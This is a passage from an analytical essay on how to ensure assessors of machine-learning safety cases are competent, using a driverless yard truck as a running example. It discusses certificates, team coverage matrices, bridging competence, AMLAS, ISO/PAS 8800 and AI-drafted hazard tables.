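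This is one company's scheme, so its list doesn't show whether the field has enough qualified people. Plenty of people may have the same knowledge with another certificate or none. The 17 may have let their certificates lapse because no employer or regulator wanted them, or UL may not have updated the page after they renewed. An authority couldn't tell which from the list, and that weakens the argument that certificates are easy to check.

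Expiry dates for qualifications are still useful because the subject changes quickly. Someone who trained on a draft of ISO/PAS 8800 may not know what is in the final version. Point 7.1 sets no deadline for assessors to refresh their knowledge, although the same regulation limits a manufacturer's safety-management certificate to three years.

### Would a qualified assessor find the bad test?

An assessor could satisfy every item in point 7.1 without ever having examined a training set. Such an assessor would know how to trace a fault through a controller but might accept a random split of near-identical video frames into training and test sets.

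The tests in the EU regulation show why this matters. The authority has to simulate a fault in a unit of the vehicle and check the response, which is classic functional safety. A network that overlooks a crouching worker has no such fault, so this test can't expose the problem. The authority must also test scenarios that are critical for detection, such as an object that is hard to detect, and it chooses many of these itself. Most assessors would think of testing a person in a dark coat at dusk. A network can also miss a person standing seven metres away on an ordinary afternoon, which few assessors would think to test.

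Defenders of the current list can reasonably reply that missed detections already fall under SOTIF. A good SOTIF assessor would ask for the detection rate in night rain and whether fog could blind both of the truck's detectors at once. The regulation mentions rain, shadows and low sun.

SOTIF training is less likely to help when the fault lies in how the developer produced the numbers. In the trial with 30,000 frames from 60 drives, the developer could show good results for every kind of weather and still have far less evidence than one would expect from the frame count. The assessor has to ask how the team collected and counted its data to see this, and studying fog and sensors does not necessarily teach an assessor to ask.

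Another reply is that legislators can extend the list. Adding machine learning to point 7.1 would take one line, and they could cite ISO/PAS 8800. The UN bodies are also working on AI more directly. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a Dutch proposal from October 2026 for an AI management system that would require manufacturers to control their data, model development, testing and updates. Japan wants to review the rules for "end-to-end" driving, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. It is concerned that investigators may be unable to reproduce such a model's behaviour or trace the cause of an accident.

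According to GlobalAutoRegs's summaries, neither proposal sets a qualification for assessors. Requiring manufacturers to manage training data would still give authorities a practical reason to employ people who can judge whether they do it well. Progress will probably be slow. The working group for the next phase of Regulation 185 first meets on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments. In the EU, even after the March 2026 amendment, point 7.1 still cites ISO/PAS 21448, a preliminary specification that ISO replaced with a full standard in 2022.

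Some of the work on guidance for the UN rules favours evidence of competence over set qualifications. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal that would have manufacturers show why others can have confidence in the competence of the people who run their simulations, "rather than prescribing specific qualifications". They could use records of experience, training and supervision, or evidence about their management systems. The proposal doesn't cover assessors, who have to satisfy outsiders as well as their own employer. It does raise a fair concern about fixed lists of qualifications, which can exclude capable people who gained their experience somewhere the drafters hadn't considered.

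### What a certificate shows about judgement

Even a perfect syllabus would not show whether the holder of a qualification can apply what it covers, and under HSE's guidance, a certificate does not replace an assessment of competence. An assessor has to notice a test compromised by data leakage that nobody has pointed out, in a safety case of several hundred pages, while the developer waits for a decision. An exam question that asks for the definition of data leakage tests very little of this ability.

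A certificate is better evidence of competence when the exam fails more of the candidates who can't do the job. In a hypothetical group of 100 candidates, 30 would spot a leaky test in a real safety case. A written exam passes 27 of those 30, but it also passes 42 of the other 70 because they have memorised the definition. Only 27 of the 69 certificate holders, or 39%, would then spot a leaky test in practice. An authority that hired only certificate holders would do slightly better than one that hired at random, which could expect 30%.

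Suppose the examiners instead give each candidate a realistic safety case with several planted faults and ask for a written assessment. Of the 30 capable candidates, 24 pass, along with only 7 of the others, so 77% of the 31 who pass can do the job. However, six capable candidates fail, compared with three on the written exam.

These figures are invented, but they suggest that regulators who want qualified assessors should specify the form of the exam as well as its subjects. A practical exam would be expensive because somebody has to write convincing safety cases with known faults, experienced assessors have to mark the answers, and the examiners need new cases once former candidates discuss the old ones.

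## The view that the team as a whole should cover every topic

An assessor who passed that kind of practical exam would be good at finding leaky tests, but she might know nothing about how repair crews end up in live lanes or how an attacker could reach the truck's controller over the yard's wireless network. Judging the truck takes knowledge of yard operations, safety engineering, training data, model testing, security and human factors, which is the study of how people behave around machines and procedures. If one assessor in five knew each subject well enough, and knowledge of each were independent of the others, only 1 in 15,625 (5⁶) would know all six. Real skills cluster, so the true share must be higher, but a regulator who required all six would have very few people to choose from.

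Supporters of team competence would require the team to include someone competent in each topic, but would not require anyone to be competent in all of them. A specialist in model testing who has never been in a yard can then take part, and so can the yard manager, whom an exam in machine learning would probably exclude.

### Team rules in auditing

Auditors already work in teams that cover the necessary topics between them. In *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) list what an AI audit requires: audit theory, knowledge of the client's industry, general IT experience, deep technical knowledge of AI, and ethical, cultural and legal expertise. They think one person is unlikely to have all this, so teams will realistically have to do the work. The paper came out of a University of Tokyo study group that had met about once a month since June 2022 and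 interviewed experts. Three of its six authors worked for the accounting firm Deloitte. The group did not compare teams with single auditors, so its view is informed opinion.

HITRUST, an American organisation that runs a certification scheme for information security, also takes this view in its guidance on assessing the cybersecurity of AI systems. It says the team should collectively understand types of AI model and how developers build them, threats to AI systems, risk management and the relevant law, and should have assessed AI systems before. Thirteen people from twelve firms, including PwC and Grant Thornton, drew up the guidance in 2024. They declined to recommend any professional certificate in AI because the subject was too new to their field.

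The working group also allowed for teams that have never assessed an AI system. Such a team can put a letter on file describing how it made up for its inexperience, such as by training before the job. The letter records the gap, but training is a poor substitute for having examined real cases. The group's members also came from the kind of firms that would have to turn work away under a stricter rule.

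The oldest team rules come from audits of management systems, which are a company's policies and procedures for matters such as quality or information security. ISO 19011 is the international guidance on these audits. The public draft of its latest edition (ISO, 2025) states that auditors need not all have the same competence, as long as the team's overall competence is sufficient. The final version, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (ISO, 2026), appeared in May 2026. The only main change its foreword mentions is remote auditing, so the team rule is very probably still included.

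ISO 19011 once had an annex listing the competence required for particular disciplines. ISO removed it in the 2018 edition because there were too many disciplines to cover, so the person who manages an audit now has to work out the topics each time.

Organisations that certify management systems must also follow a stricter standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. NABCB, the board that accredits such organisations in India, reproduces many of the standard's clauses in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). One clause requires the team to have "the totality of the competences" that the certifier has identified for the audit. The checklist also reproduces clauses from ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for organisations that certify AI management systems. BSI presented that standard as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers.

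Under ISO/IEC 42006, one auditor need not have every competence, but each must meet a minimum. According to NABCB, everyone on the team must be able to apply knowledge of AI, management systems and auditing, and members may divide up only the technical aspects of the activity they audit. Each auditor also needs four years' experience in information technology or data protection, at least a year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of audit training.

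The yard manager has twenty years of experience in the yard but none in IT, so she could not be an auditor under these rules. She could join as a technical expert, but an auditor would have to accompany her and direct her work. Requiring a minimum knowledge of AI lets every auditor follow the machine-learning specialist's argument. In the truck's case, though, it would mean that the person who knows how crews get into live lanes could only be an adviser.

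None of these ISO standards was written for judging whether a truck is safe. An auditor of the truck maker's AI management system could confirm that the company has a procedure for checking test data without finding out that the data leaked. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products. ISO 19011 allows its guidance to be used for other kinds of audit if special attention is paid to the competence needed. A safety assessor can therefore adopt the rule that the team as a whole should cover every topic, but has to work out which topics to include.

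### What Article 31 requires of notified bodies

The EU's AI Act, which comes closer to product safety, requires a notified body to assess some high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 31* lists the conditions for such bodies. Paragraph 10 requires a body to have "the requisite competence in the specific field" for all its tasks, including those it gives to outsiders. Under paragraph 11, it must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff available with experience of the relevant types of AI system and of "data and data computing". It must also know enough to evaluate outsiders' work.

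The article has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 31*. Under an amending regulation from the Council of the European Union (2026), bodies that already assess products under certain other EU laws may also assess the products' AI, if the authorities have checked the bodies against Article 31's rules on independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act itself within 18 months of the amendment entering into force.

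Unlike the vehicle regulations, Article 31 mentions data. But paragraph 11 applies to the organisation, so a notified body could employ a test statistician and still send a team without one. Paragraph 10 arguably rules this out, since the team would lack competence in the field, but the article has no list of topics to check the team against. The Act's codes, in ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XIV*, set out which types of AI system a body may assess but do not divide a single assessment into topics.

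### Building a coverage matrix

A coverage matrix is a table showing each team member's level of competence in each topic of an assessment. It lets an outsider check whether the team is good enough for a particular safety case.

The topics should come from the safety case. For each claim, the lead assessor asks what someone would need to know to discover that it was false. Checking "The truck stops within 8.75 metres" requires knowledge of sensors and control, checking "The network detects anyone 12 metres ahead" requires knowledge of training data and model testing, and checking "repair crews stay out of live lanes" requires knowledge of yard operations and human factors. Ema and colleagues describe the parts of an AI service that an audit may have to examine, including the trained model, the cameras, the servers and the organisation that runs them. A lead assessor could go through those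 parts to look for topics they had missed when going through the claims.

Each topic then needs a required level. A simple scale runs from 0 to 3:

- 0: no useful knowledge
- 1: can follow a specialist's explanation
- 2: has working knowledge and can find ordinary faults alone
- 3: can judge new or disputed evidence and argue with the developer's experts

The level should be high where a mistake could kill someone or where the kind of evidence is unfamiliar. It's best to set the levels before choosing the team, because a manager who already has people in mind will be tempted to require whatever those people know.

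An evaluator then rates each person on evidence. The ISO draft recommends at least two methods from a list that includes employment records, interviews, exams, feedback and watching the person work. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a competent evaluator to observe a new auditor conducting an audit. For model testing, the evaluator could use the practical exam's safety case with planted faults.

The team covers the topics if, for every topic, its best member reaches the required level. In symbols, let *r*(*t*) be the level required for topic *t*, and *s*(*p*, *t*) the level of person *p* in that topic. The rule is

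max over *p* of *s*(*p*, *t*) ≥ *r*(*t*), for every *t*.

If a topic fails this test, the lead assessor has to bring in a specialist, give someone more training and rate them again, or decline the job. Certifiers of AI management systems may not outsource their work to another organisation, but NABCB's checklist shows that they may hire an individual expert, because the standard does not count an individual contract as outsourcing.

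The lead assessor next assigns each claim to a named reviewer who has the required level in its topic. A claim that draws on several topics needs a reviewer for each topic and one person who answers for the whole claim. Investigators can then find out who accepted the detector's test results. Being able to do this was one of the main attractions of qualifying each assessor. Ema and colleagues warn that very few people would agree to do AI audits if the legal responsibility were too heavy, and suggest insurance or exemptions. A reviewer would probably be more willing to answer for three claims about model testing than for the entire truck.

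Before it opens the safety case, the team also needs rules for settling disagreements and for sign-off, because once two reviewers disagree, each will favour whichever rule suits them.

Finally, the lead assessor revisits the matrix whenever the system changes. Ema and colleagues suggest that annual audits may not suit a technology that changes so fast. If the truck's maker replaced the camera with lidar, the team would need someone who understands lidar and its data, even if last year's matrix had no gaps.

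### The yard truck's team

Suppose the lead assessor for the truck chooses six topics and proposes a team of an operations manager, a functional-safety engineer and a machine-learning engineer. After the first check, she adds a test statistician, shown in the last column.

| Topic | Required | Operations manager | Functional-safety engineer | Machine-learning engineer | Best of the three | Test statistician |
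|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site operations | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Hazard analysis | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Data and training | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Model testing | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | **2** | 3 |
| Sensors and control | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Human factors | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

None of the first three people reaches the required level 3 in model testing, but a manager who compared averages would still approve the team. The required levels add up to 16, an average of 2.67, and the team's best scores also add up to 16. The totals match because the functional-safety engineer is one level above the requirement in sensors and control, although that extra expertise does not help anyone judge a test set.

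This gap could easily matter. The machine-learning engineer, at level 2, would look for leaked images and ask for results by weather, but he might still accept 30,000 frames without a miss as strong evidence, although they came from only 60 drives. The test statistician, at level 3, would ask how many drives there were. With her on the team, at least one member reaches the required level in each of the six topics, so the matrix is complete.

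### Problems between specialisms

The four reviewers can each do their own job well and still approve a dangerous truck. Suppose the statistician confirms that the network misses a person in 1% of frames, and the functional-safety engineer confirms that the truck stops in time if it detects people from 12 metres. Both are right, but the team still needs to know how often the network misses a person for seven frames in a row, which would use up the truck's margin.

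If 1% of frames are missed and misses are independent, the chance of missing seven given frames in a row is 0.01⁷, or 1 in 100 trillion. If the miss rate is still 1% but one miss makes a miss in the next frame 90% likely, the chance is 0.01 × 0.9⁶, or about 1 in 190. The engineer doesn't know that misses tend to cluster, and the statistician doesn't know that seven in a row can kill someone, so neither has a reason to raise the question.

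A team needs bridging competence to notice such a problem, meaning that one person has working knowledge of two linked topics. On the scale used for the truck, this requires at least level 2 in both. Nobody has this for hazard analysis and model testing. The operations manager has levels 2 and 0 respectively, the functional-safety engineer 3 and 1, the machine-learning engineer 0 and 2, and the statistician 1 and 3.

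Six topics make 15 pairs, and only five of those pairs have a team member with level 2 in both topics. A team doesn't need such a person for every pair, because few claims depend on, say, both training data and human factors. But this team's two machine-learning engineers, if the statistician counts as one, know data and testing, while their two colleagues know the other four topics. It is worrying that no one has working knowledge on both sides. The National Academies found the same separation between the professions, and this team has it even though its matrix is complete.

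One remedy is to train somebody already on the team. If the functional-safety engineer rose from level 1 to level 2 in model testing, he could link it with hazard analysis and with sensors and control. He would be well placed to ask about seven missed frames, since the answer also depends on braking. The statistician could instead rise from level 1 to level 2 in hazard analysis. She already has level 2 in data and training, so she could link hazards with both machine-learning topics. That would help if the concern were which dangerous situations the training images left out.

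The lead assessor could also add a fifth person, such as a safety engineer with levels 1, 2, 1, 2, 2 and 0 from another driverless-vehicle project. She would close the gap but would not raise the team's highest level in any topic, so a manager who looked only at coverage would see no reason to pay her. The lead assessor therefore has to list the linked topics and check them separately.

Even this won't catch a problem that involves three or four topics, such as a crew that hurries in the rain, at night, in front of a dirty camera. Under the ISO draft, auditors should follow a process from start to finish, including its connections with other processes, and confer from time to time. The truck's reviewers could do this by working through one accident together, each stating what they had assumed about the others' topics. The functional-safety engineer would have to say that he had assumed the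 network detects a person by 12 metres and keeps detecting them, and the statistician could tell him that it doesn't.

### Topics that nobody listed

The truck's matrix has no row for security. If the maker sends new versions of the network to the truck wirelessly, an attacker might be able to install a version that ignores people. Perhaps nobody on the team knows how to judge that risk, even though every topic in the matrix has a reviewer at the required level. The 61508 Association warns that the worst shortcomings tend to be in areas a project has not addressed, and this applies to assessments too.

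Deriving topics from the claims makes this worse in one respect, because if the developer never thought about attackers, the safety case will contain no claim about them and the matrix will omit them too. A lead assessor can reduce the risk by also checking the hazard list, past accidents and outside guidance such as HITRUST's, which includes threats to models and their data. She can also ask someone outside the team to look for missing topics. Like all four views on assessor competence, this still relies on a person noticing what is absent, but a missing topic is easier to spot in a six-line table than in a safety case of several hundred pages.

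### An expert nobody can challenge

One good person per topic satisfies the coverage rule, so the team may have nobody who can tell when that person is wrong. Critics usually have the machine-learning specialist in mind, but in the truck's team the statistician and the machine-learning engineer can check each other, because each has at least level 2 in the other's main subject. The team can't check the operations manager in the same way, because she has level 3 in site operations and the next-best colleague has level 1. If she says that crews always close a lane before working in it, the others will probably believe her. The same is true of human factors and of the functional-safety engineer's work on sensors and control.

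The obvious reply is to require a second person, at level 2 or above, for any topic in which a single mistake could kill someone. For site operations, this might be a shift supervisor from another yard who spends one day with the team. Someone who trained under the operations manager would be a poor choice, because two people with the same training can miss the same problems.

Colleagues at level 1 can also test the expert's verdict by asking her to write down what evidence would change her mind, and then checking whether anyone has looked for it. If the operations manager answers "a crew in a lane that the control room shows as live", a colleague with no experience of yards can search the incident log for such a case.

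### Specialists outvoted by the board

A team's competence is of little use if the people who decide can ignore it. Suppose the four reviewers vote on whether the detector's tests are adequate, and the statistician loses three to one. The colleagues who outvoted her have levels 0, 1 and 2 in model testing. Under the coverage rule, the team's level is that of its best member, but a majority can decide without that member. The same can happen when the report goes to the developer's safety review board, where perhaps one of the seven members understands the objection.

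The reply is to sign off each claim separately. A claim would count as supported only if its named reviewer agreed, and nobody could overrule that reviewer without a written opinion from someone else with the required level of competence. The board could still decide to run the truck at half speed in daylight, or to accept the risk, since weighing risk against benefit is its job. But it would have to record that the claim was unsupported, and it could not vote to treat a weak test as a strong one.

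Under ISO/IEC 42006, as NABCB reproduces it, the person who makes the certification decision may have more general knowledge only if another employee with the technical competence has reviewed the audit report. The ISO draft recommends that the report include any unresolved disagreement between the team and the organisation it audited, but leaves the team leader to prevent or resolve disputes within the team. A safety assessment should record those disputes too, because a lone dissenter may be the only person who understands the problem.

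If each specialist has a veto, an over-cautious statistician could block the truck for months by requesting more test drives. The second opinion would then protect the developer, but only if someone qualified to give it is available at short notice, which a small assessment company may find difficult to arrange.

### Levels that people give themselves

This depends on the ratings in the matrix being accurate. If the machine-learning engineer had rated himself 3 in model testing instead of 2, the first team would have appeared complete and nobody would have called the statistician.

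The coverage rule makes such mistakes more harmful because it takes the highest score for each topic, which tends to pick out whoever overrates themselves. Suppose nobody on a team has level 3 in model testing, but each member has a 10% chance of claiming it. In a team of four, the chance that at least one person claims it is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. In a team of ten it is about 65%, so adding people makes a false sense of coverage more likely.

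The standards deal with this by having someone else rate each person's competence. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires people to demonstrate their competence before they take responsibility for any work, and the certifier must show that its evaluation methods are effective. But the evaluator also has to be competent, and an assessment company hiring its first test statistician has nobody who can judge her. It would have to borrow an evaluator from a university or another company, or use a practical exam written by outside experts. Here the team view needs an idea from the view that each assessor should hold a qualification, because an outside body that tests people in one topic would save every company from inventing its own test. Such a qualification could be much narrower than one covering all of safety engineering and machine learning.

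Written descriptions of each level also help. A regulator can check a description such as "has found a serious fault in another team's test data, and a named person can confirm it" with one phone call, whereas "Level 3 in model testing" means little.

### The cost for small firms

A team costs more than one person. Suppose an assessor charges €1,000 a day and needs ten days to assess the truck. One assessor would cost €10,000, and four working ten days each would cost €40,000, which might be more than a small truck maker earns from its first sale.

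Not every reviewer has to read everything, however. If each examines only the claims in their own specialism, the functional-safety engineer might need eight days, the machine-learning engineer four, the statistician three and the operations manager two. Two more days of joint discussion among all four would bring the total to 25 days and €25,000, which is still two and a half times the price of one assessor. Dropping the joint days would save €8,000 but remove the part of the review most likely to reveal the problem of the seven frames.

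Existing rules make some allowance for the cost of a full team but do not remove it. Ema and colleagues expect budgets to limit the size of an audit team. Under Article 31 of the EU AI Act, notified bodies must take account of a provider's size and the complexity of its system, but Article 34 requires them to maintain the rigour and level of protection set by law. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a technical expert's time does not count towards the planned duration of an audit, so a client who needs a specialist pays for one on top of the auditors' days. Large developers can afford this more easily. Six people, for example, reviewed a safety case for one of Google DeepMind's models. A small company may also have to wait for an assessor, as the European Commission has reported delays in designating assessment bodies under the Act.

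Small firms can reduce the bill and make the truck safer by relying less on the network. Since the topics come from the claims in the safety case, fewer claims about the network mean fewer specialists. If the maker fenced off the whole route and fitted each gate with a simple switch that stopped the truck whenever someone opened it, the safety case would no longer have to claim that the network detects people. The lead assessor could then drop data, training and model testing from the matrix. A functional-safety engineer and an operations manager could judge what remained, including the risk from drivers propping gates open on hot days.

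## The view that evidence should be laid out so safety generalists can judge it

If a truck maker cannot fence off its whole route, it still has to persuade an assessor that its neural network detects people. Supporters of legible evidence think an experienced safety generalist can judge this if the developer presents the evidence clearly enough.

No reviewer of a nuclear power station is an expert in all of metallurgy, reactor physics, control software and earthquakes, so reviewers rely on the operator to state each claim about the plant and show which evidence supports it. Safety cases of this kind are mandatory in British defence, nuclear power and railways, according to *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that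 engineers also turned to safety cases when ordinary software first spread into safety-critical systems.

The developer is the obvious party to lay out the evidence, because it knows where its images came from and which tests it abandoned. An assessor who has to find this in raw files will spend days on it, and a small truck maker must pay for that time. A good write-up by one machine-learning specialist can serve every board, assessor and regulator that reads it.

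### AMLAS, stage by stage

The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building a safety case for one learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages that run alongside development. At the end of each stage, the engineers fill in a template for part of the argument, drawn as a diagram of claims, assumptions and evidence. The first diagram contains the claim that the component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment, with blanks for the component's name and for documents that describe the system and its surroundings.

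| Stage | What the developer produces | What a generalist can ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, with descriptions of the system and its surroundings | Which hazard does each requirement control, and what else would prevent the harm? |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, and a check that they match stage 1 | If the model only just meets these numbers, is the truck safe? |
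| 3. Data | Data requirements, three data sets, a log of how the team made them, and validation results | Where do the images come from, and which conditions have the fewest? |
| 4. Learning | The model, a development log and internal test results | How many models did the team train, and why did it choose this one? |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that the developers have not used, and a justification of those data | Who chose the test data, and could the developers see them? |
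| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions, integration tests and monitoring plans | How does the truck differ from the test computer, and who will notice if an assumption stops being true? |

Suppose the yard truck's maker applies AMLAS to the requirement to detect anyone in the truck's path from at least 12 metres away. In the first stage, the engineers assign this requirement to the detector without mentioning machine learning. Hawkins and colleagues give a similar example, in which a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians on or near it. The engineers also consider other safeguards, because a switch that stops the truck when a gate opens would let them set a less demanding requirement for the detector.

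In the second stage, they make the requirement measurable. Seven missed frames in a row would use up the truck's margin, so they might allow no more than three, except in 1 approach out of 10,000. They also list the conditions in which this must hold, such as rain, fog, glare and a partly hidden person. The yard manager can tell them how bad each of these gets.

The third stage covers the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The team might require images taken from the height of the truck's camera, people in every listed combination of conditions, marks that enclose the whole person, and enough crouching workers. The team then builds separate data sets for development, internal testing and final verification.

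The developers next train many candidate networks and choose one. A network that misses fewer people may also brake more often for shadows, so they log how they weighed the two kinds of error.

In the fifth stage, the chosen network is tested on the verification data, which the developers have never seen and should contain more hard cases than ordinary driving. Even with no failures, the team would need about 30,000 separate approaches to support the limit of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. If the safety case reports 600, a generalist who knows to divide 3 by the number of tests can see that this is far too few.

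Finally, the team installs the network on the truck's own computer. A small computer may need a compressed version with less precise settings, so the team repeats the tests on that computer. It also records its assumptions about the yard, such as the colour of the work jackets, and decides who will watch for changes.

AMLAS leaves some of the hardest judgements to its users. Paterson and colleagues consider it an open question how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements and how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds. They exclude large language models, and the method mainly covers networks trained on labelled examples. Hawkins and colleagues also expect users to understand the basics of machine learning, which many generalists would first have to learn.

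### AMLAS in the health service

England's National Health Service has used AMLAS to train clinical safety officers, the kind of reviewer that supporters of legible evidence have in mind. These officers are usually clinicians trained in risk management, and they oversee the safety case for health software. The University of York's *How does training the NHS workforce make AI in healthcare safer?* describes a one-day pilot course for 100 delegates from NHS Digital, which ran the service's national computer systems. A deeper course followed for 25 clinical safety officers, clinicians and developers. It was built around AMLAS and a detailed case study, and York ran it twice.

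Participants said that they understood the subject better, had corrected some misconceptions and thought differently about safe deployment. This feedback is encouraging, but York reports no test of whether participants then found more faults in a safety case. According to York's project page, *Safety Assurance FRamework for Machine Learning in the Healthcare Domain (SAFR)*, the partners also introduced AI assurance into NHS Digital's training syllabus for clinical safety.

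The evidence that AMLAS exposes omissions is slightly better. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues held three one-hour workshops with each of two manufacturers for *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (2022). One manufacturer makes software that helps radiologists read mammograms, and the other makes software that predicts which patients are likely to need unplanned care. Both mostly inferred safety from performance scores. Neither set explicit safety requirements for its data or kept a model development log as part of its safety process. A clinical safety officer with the six-stage table could have noticed these gaps without knowing how to train a neural network.

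The review also found that AMLAS does not specify where clinicians should take part and gives too little guidance on monitoring after deployment. The researchers could not agree on which AMLAS data heading should cover distribution shift. The review is weak evidence of how well the method works, because it involved only two manufacturers and one of its authors helped develop AMLAS. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* now gives users healthcare considerations to read alongside AMLAS.

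Clinicians can also find hazards that a machine-learning test would miss. Jia and colleagues studied software that looks for prostate cancer in tissue images and had already passed regulatory review. They mapped how pathologists used it in practice and drew diagrams linking each hazard to its causes, controls and consequences, for discussion with people from different professions. Paterson and colleagues report a hazard that emerged only in deployment, in which the software correctly flags a slide as cancerous but marks too little of the tissue as suspicious. The slide would count as correct in an accuracy score, but a pathologist might overlook the unmarked cancer.

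### Doubts written into the argument

A developer can fill in an argument diagram without thinking about why it might be wrong. Adelard's templates, which Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for Britain's defence research laboratory, are meant to prevent this. They cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a monitor for the learned component, a learned sensor, and later changes to the system.

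Each template links claims to evidence through an explicit argument, and the user adds defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim. Suppose the truck's maker claims that the network works in night rain and cites 500 test images. One defeater is that all 500 come from the same wet night. The maker must then supply better evidence, show that the objection does not matter, or accept the remaining risk. A separate branch covers why the evidence should be trusted.

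Bloomfield and colleagues want scaffolding that helps users develop their own reasoning, rather than something like a template for a will, where the user only fills in details. They list common defeaters with possible answers, which gives a generalist objections to try. They also collected ideas at two workshops with defence staff and outside experts. But they concede that setting an acceptable threshold for a learned component takes expertise in both risk management and machine learning, because someone has to translate statistical confidence into risk. This concession is serious because the whole safety case may depend on the threshold.

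A more recent proposal is meant to give engineers and notified bodies one document that serves both. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and requires a notified body to assess safety components that use machine learning, which would probably include the yard truck's detector. In *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) want developers to write an "efficient assurance argument" that an assessor can judge without testing the complete system. The argument needs precise claims, models and assumptions that the assessor can check, rigorous reasoning, and a development process built around it with tools people already trust.

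They would also keep checking the argument after the product goes on sale. An indicator might raise an alarm when a detector misses a person for five frames in a row. For the truck, the alarm would come two frames before the margin ran out, although another sensor or a human reviewer would have to detect the person first.

Under the proposal, the assessor would examine claims, arguments and evidence in isolation, which risks hiding problems that lie between specialisms, such as the seven missed frames. The idea is also untested, and neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act mentions assurance arguments. Locherer and colleagues acknowledge that small companies may struggle with the cost and that assessors may lack the know-how. They also warn that a network could memorise a fixed catalogue of tests, such as detecting a black cylinder. They suggest that the certifying authority hold back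 its own representative data, but the authority would then need someone who knows what representative data look like.

### German signs on British roads

A worked example for ISO/PAS 8800, a car-industry specification, gives a good idea of how much a generalist can judge from a well-organised file. The specification requires developers to produce set documents at each phase of an AI system's life and to trace data requirements back to safety requirements. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, applies it to a detector of traffic signs for British roads, in steps that closely follow AMLAS.

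The images come from Germany, and the developer justifies using them by noting that the cameras are comparable and by removing signs that Britain does not use. A generalist can see this justification in the file and object that removing signs does not add the British ones that Germany lacks. Signs also usually stand on the right of the road in Germany and on the left in Britain.

The image collection may also be too small. The developer must cover every viable combination of six conditions, including four levels of rain, four of fog and four angles of glare. The full table has 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, so covering all of them for each of the 43 classes of sign would take at least 74,304 images. The collection has about 52,000. Some combinations cannot occur, and the developer adds synthetic images of heavy rain, but a generalist could reasonably ask how many viable combinations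 the images cover.

The developer also requires an equal number of images of each sign. The team has too few images of some wildlife warnings, so it merges those warnings into one class, which evens out the counts without adding any real images of deer signs.

A reviewer can also catch some errors by reading carefully, without knowing how a network learns. Hawkins gives the requirement that, where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, this allows the component to detect a sign that isn't there in 98% of frames. Paterson and colleagues use the same example with a limit of less than 1%, which is presumably what Hawkins meant.

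The same reader would probably miss other weaknesses. The developer sets aside 20% of the images of each class for internal tests, but Hawkins does not specify whether near-identical images of the same sign are kept in the same set. If they aren't, the test data have leaked, but the file still contains a development set, a test set and a good result.

The main performance requirement is a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false alarms and errors of position, so a generalist cannot easily tell whether a detector that scores 0.90 will meet the safety requirement of finding stop signs in 95% of frames. Hawkins says the developer must justify the threshold, and an assessor then has to judge the justification. The network also maintains its score up to a haze level of 0.5, but this result means little until someone relates the artificial haze to metres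 of visibility in real fog.

Structuring the evidence helps a generalist see that an item is missing or that two numbers are inconsistent. It helps much less when the item is present but the data do not represent the real world.

### Two identical failure tables

A completed template is even weaker evidence when an AI system may have filled it in. Engineers now use large language models to draft hazard analyses, including the FMEA tables that score possible failures. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, points out that two such tables can look identical even if engineers thought hard about one and barely examined the other. For the truck, one team might spend two weeks in the yard and use AI only to format its table, while another might edit an AI-written table for an afternoon and accept it. An assessor who sees only the tables cannot tell which team produced which.

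Siddique describes four ways an AI draft can narrow an engineer's thinking. The engineer tends to stay within the draft's categories, so an engineer given a table about brakes, lenses and missed pedestrians may never think of the repair crew in a live lane. Checking the listed items takes time away from searching for others. The engineer may also drop a good idea because the AI did not have it. Finally, managers who see a draft appear in minutes may shorten the schedule.

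The paper turns this into a simple model. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, and an engineer working alone would find 85 of them while the AI would find 65. An engineer who reviewed the AI's list at full ability would find about 30 of the remaining 35, for a total of 95. Siddique instead multiplies the engineer's ability by 0.8 for the narrower view, 0.3 for the effort left for searching, 0.7 for the ideas the engineer keeps, and 0.6 for the shorter schedule. The product is about 0.1, so the engineer finds only 3 more hazards, for a total of 68. If the engineer works first and the AI then suggests additions, the model gives a total of 90.

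These results are theoretical, since Siddique chose the factors as plausible illustrations and says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The advantage of working first also depends on applying the shorter schedule only to the team that starts from the AI's list. With the same cut in time, the engineer who works first would find 51 hazards alone and about 67 with the AI's additions, slightly fewer than the 68. Siddique also makes an arithmetic error, stating that an AI must find at least 74% of hazards before reviewing its draft matches the engineer working alone, when the formula gives about 84%.

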